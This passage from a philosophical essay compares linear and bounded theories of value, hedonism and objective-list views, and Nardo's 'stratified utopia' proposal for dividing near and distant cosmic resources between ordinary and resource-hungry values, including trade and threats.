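The person with ten free hours could keep one for friends and lose very little pleasure. Here the last unit of matter adds as much pleasure as the first. Each unit kept for friendship therefore reduces total pleasure by 99 units, however little matter is left, so a maximizer has no reason to stop before all of it is used for pleasure.

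On Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, all this pleasure might be worth very little without friendship, though an objective-list theorist might think it is still worth something. The model treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If four of five factors are 1 and the fifth is 0.03, their average is 0.81 but their product is 0.03. No amount of happiness can then make up for the loss of another factor.

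Hedonism implies that we should fill the universe with hedonium only when combined with something like the *total view* in population ethics, on which an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it. Hedonism is a theory of what makes a life good, and it leaves open how many lives there should be. A hedonist who cared only about making existing people happy might have no use for most of the galaxies.

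### Value that grows in proportion, and value that levels off

Whether hedonium leaves room for anything else depends on how value grows with resources. On a *linear* theory, twice the resources can always produce twice the value. On a *bounded* theory, value has an upper limit, so further resources eventually add almost no value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare futures using gambles. They give human extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Another future has a value of 0.8 if it is as good as a gamble with an 80% chance of the best feasible future and a 20% chance of extinction. One example is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people at a time live on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with very little suffering anywhere.

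The value of common-sense utopia differs greatly between linear and bounded theories. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear theory even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would be much smaller than that society, so on a linear theory it is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a bounded theory that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 out of 1, it is about 80,000 times as good as the gamble. Many people will find the bounded verdict much more sensible.

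A formula shows how little a bounded theory may need. Let the value of $g$ well-used galaxies be

$$v(g) = \frac{g}{g+1}.$$

One galaxy then gives half the highest possible value, and 99 galaxies give 99% of it. The other galaxies, more than 19.99 billion of them, can add no more than the last 1%, so a civilization guided by this theory would have almost no use for them.

A bound doesn't help if it is too high. If the 1 in the formula becomes 2 trillion, half of the reachable galaxies give 50.2% of the value of all of them, so the theory behaves almost exactly like a linear one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think something similar happens if the bound applies to the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably so large that it contains many other civilizations, so anything humans add is a tiny part of the total. Over such a small part of the curve, the first galaxy and the last add almost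 the same amount.

The bound must therefore apply to the *difference* that humanity makes. Awkwardly, theories of this kind can rank one option above another even when the lower-ranked option gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every possible level of value.

A theory of value also has to say how bad things count. Suppose that a theory scores goods and bads separately, gives each its own limit, and treats the two alike. Suppose too that a common-sense utopia around a single star gets halfway to the upper limit. If a civilization spreads to all $10^{22}$ reachable stars and uses just one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources for something bad, the bads amount to a whole star system's worth and lower the total by at least half of the maximum. The future then misses most of its potential value, however good the rest of it is. On such a theory, a few galaxies are enough to achieve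 its ideals, but what happens in all the others still matters a great deal.

The alternative, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying the limit, avoids the problem but creates another. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel the happiness elsewhere, the future is worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this strange, and conclude that very few plausible theories are easy to satisfy.

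That conclusion rests on intuitions about which implications are too strange to accept, and the linear theory's implication that we should prefer a 0.001% chance is strange as well. The argument is stronger evidence that every theory has uncomfortable implications than that a bounded one is false. MacAskill also notes that further resources might add less and less value even for total utilitarians. If they cared most about the chance of producing infinite value, for example, they would try the most promising methods first, so later resources would raise that chance by less.

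### Nardo's near and distant resources

Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* proposes a way to satisfy both kinds of theory. Nardo distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and enjoying weekend parties, from "exotic" ones, such as maximizing total well-being. Mundane values require only human-scale quantities, give most weight to the near future, and are tied to particular places and physical things. Exotic values call for as many resources as possible, regardless of place or time, so galaxies that nobody can reach for billions of years would satisfy them.

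In a stratified utopia, the resources near Earth go to ordinary values, and the distant ones go to values that take a lot of resources to satisfy. Earth might be much like today's world, but without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people would live for centuries or inhabit simulated worlds, and the outermost galaxies might hold hedonium or something stranger.

Let $x$ be the share of near resources that goes to resource-hungry values, and $y$ their share of distant resources. In Nardo's example, the two sides score

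$$U_{\text{ordinary}} = 100(1-x) + (1-y), \qquad U_{\text{hungry}} = x + 100y.$$

| Division | $x$ | $y$ | Ordinary values | Resource-hungry values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary values take everything | 0 | 0 | 101 | 0 |
| Resource-hungry values take everything | 1 | 1 | 0 | 101 |
| Equal shares of both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Each takes what it wants least | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each takes what it wants most | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

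When each side takes the kind of resource it values most, each gets 100 out of a possible 101. This is close to the ideal point, where both would get 101, even though the two sides disagree about how to use every resource. They can both do this well because each side values one kind of resource 100 times as much as the other, and they favor different kinds. Nardo adds that two standard theories of bargaining recommend this division if the fallback is equal shares. One maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the other makes their gains proportional to the most each could gain.

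The plan might still deprive people near Earth of knowledge, a good on many objective lists. Nardo wants "firewalls" to keep them from learning about the outer regions, since ordinary concerns might seem trivial beside cosmic projects. This ignorance would help them keep their traditions, but they wouldn't know that their lives were worse by most standards of welfare than lives farther out. To make this less unjust, Nardo suggests moving people outward when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection.

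### Two theories that want the same galaxies

The numbers are different when each side's score is proportional to its share of the distant resources. Suppose a hedonist scores $100y$ and an objective-list theorist scores $100(1-y)$, where $y$ is now the hedonist's share. Equal shares give each of them 50. If the hedonist's share rises to 0.6, the scores are 60 and 40. Any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so no exchange can help both.

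The two sides could do better than an even split only by using the same matter for both purposes. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series from their research organization, Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that hedonists and objective-list theorists might create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise, which they call a "hybrid good". If such beings were 90% as good as the ideal on each theory, both sides would score 90 instead of 50. If they were only 10% as good, both would score 10 and would do better to divide the galaxies. The hybrid is worthwhile for two equal sides only if it achieves more than half of the ideal on both theories.

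Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the value of different uses of matter to have a heavy tail, with the very best uses far better than almost all others. If they are right, an arrangement that is close to the best on two theories at once would be a remarkable coincidence. Current evidence for a heavy tail is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but these answers concern memorable moments in human lives, not uses of matter.

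The two essays mean different things by compatibility. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two theories *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For Nardo, values are compatible if they call for *different* resources. Bliss and wisdom in the same mind would be compatible in the first sense, and the biology teacher's choir is an everyday example. Leaving Earth to the choir and distant galaxies to the hedonist would be an example of the second.

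Theories that look alike can be especially hard to reconcile. In Forethought's essay, two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Two hedonists could face the same problem if they disagreed about which experiences were best, or which physical structures produced them with the fewest resources.

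The contrast also matters to someone unsure which theory is true. Suppose she gives hedonism a 60% chance of being right and an objective-list theory 40%, and scores the best future on each at 100. If both theories are linear, handing everything to hedonists has an expected score of 60 but a 40% chance of scoring 0, while an equal split guarantees 50. If both theories are bounded as in the formula above, half of the galaxies would achieve almost all the value on either theory, so splitting them is clearly better. These calculations treat the best futures on the two theories as equally valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that other ways of comparing theories can change the best choice a great deal.

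### The case for trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about dividing resources between a bounded theory and a linear one, because a tiny share of the cosmos can nearly satisfy the bounded theory. In their main example, most people have common-sense values and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians do as they like with all the other galaxies. The majority get nearly everything they want, and the utilitarians lose about one 20-billionth of the available galaxies.

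The smaller group does not need much power at the start, because the majority would be selling something they hardly value. Forethought's essay compares the smaller group to a collector who buys most of the Roman coins showing Julius Caesar. He can do this with a tiny part of the world's wealth because he wants the coins much more than most of their owners do.

Groups with different attitudes to timing or risk could also trade. One might want resources soon, to help people already alive, and another might be willing to wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to make such deals easier, since it could find them with little effort and perhaps guarantee that both sides keep their promises.

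Nardo argues that the same division could also arise without trade. An autocrat who held both kinds of values might choose it, and even a war might produce it if each side fought hardest for the resources it wanted most. A commenter on Nardo's essay doubted the war case and expected the winner to take everything. The commenter's view seems more plausible, because a victor has no reason to leave a defeated enemy anything the victor values even slightly.

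### Ideals that the other side hates, and values that grow

Some people care about what others do with galaxies they will never visit. The same commenter imagined one person who sees nature as a hell of suffering and another who thinks life in a world managed by AI would be torture. Each would find the other's ideal terrible, so dividing the universe would leave both unhappy. Nardo replied that such conflicts are possible but rare. He added that people who care that much about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe and would be far more interested in the distant resources. The commenter was not persuaded, and neither had data on how many people hold such views.

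Ordinary values could also become resource-hungry. A small change to Nardo's example covers both problems. Let $w$ be the number of points that ordinary values lose when the other side takes all the distant resources. In the original example, $w$ is 1. It would be higher if people with ordinary values wanted distant galaxies for themselves, or if they hated what the other side would do there, and the effect on the bargain is the same in both cases. Compared with equal shares, a complete swap changes the score of ordinary values by

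$$\frac{100 - w}{2}.$$

Ordinary values gain 49.5 points from the full exchange in the original example, and this gain falls to zero when $w$ reaches 100. At $w = 150$ they would lose 25 points, but a smaller exchange could still benefit both sides. If resource-hungry values gave up all their near resources and their share of the distant ones rose only from 50% to 70%, ordinary values would gain 20 points and resource-hungry values 19.5. Mutual gain becomes impossible at $w = 10{,}000$, where both sides give distant resources 100 times as much weight as near ones. They are then in the same position as the hedonist and the objective-list theorist.

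Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to expect $w$ to rise. When people become vastly richer, they soon satisfy the desires that take few resources and spend more on those that can't be fully satisfied. These desires need not be noble. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to own more galaxies than a rival. So far, wealth doesn't seem to have made people much more generous. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year.

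Their rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in 100 people with linear preferences. Altruists also disagree with one another, so supporters of any one linear theory may control less than 1% of the galaxies, and they can't expect to gain much by trading with supporters of other linear theories.

Nardo gives some reasons why $w$ might stay low. Religious attachment to Jerusalem or the Ganges can't transfer to another galaxy. Nardo also notices that the part of a person that enjoys parties would not be pleased to learn that the universe was ten times larger, though such introspection may be unreliable. On the other hand, people might tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible, and the systems would compete for distant galaxies that their owners never cared about. An agreement would have the best chance if it were made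 early, before anyone's wants had grown.

### Threats

A willingness to bargain can also expose people to extortion. In an example from Forethought's essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

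MacAskill calculates what happens if 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If good and bad things count equally, the future falls from 100% to 98% of its potential value, because 1% is missing and another 1% does harm. If bad things count 100 times as much as good ones, there are 100 points of harm against 99 points of good, so the future is worse than nothing. Even if nobody carried out any threats, groups that refuse to make them could lose most of their resources to groups that are willing. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and they doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them.

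### How likely a stratified utopia is

Nardo estimates the chance of something like a stratified utopia at about 5%, by multiplying four numbers.

| Premise | Nardo's estimate |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whichever values want them most | 75% |
| Ordinary and resource-hungry values have comparable influence | 50% |
| The two kinds of values still want different resources | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

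Multiplying the numbers is right only if the premises are independent, and Nardo calls the calculation naive. Some of the premises probably make others more likely. If people fixed their values and signed binding agreements early, for example, ordinary values would be more likely to stay modest and the division would be more likely to last. On Nardo's own estimates, the combined probability could therefore be higher than 5%, though it can't exceed 30%, the lowest of the four. Nardo wrote in a reply to the commenter that the essay started from a desirable future and then estimated how likely it was, which tends to make a favored outcome seem more likely than it is.

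The calculation also treats all values that favor using as many resources as possible as a single side, which would put hedonists and objective-list theorists together if both wanted as many galaxies as possible. Leaving Earth to ordinary lives would protect friendship and knowledge there, but the two groups would still have to divide the distant galaxies, and any galaxy one group gained would be lost to the other.
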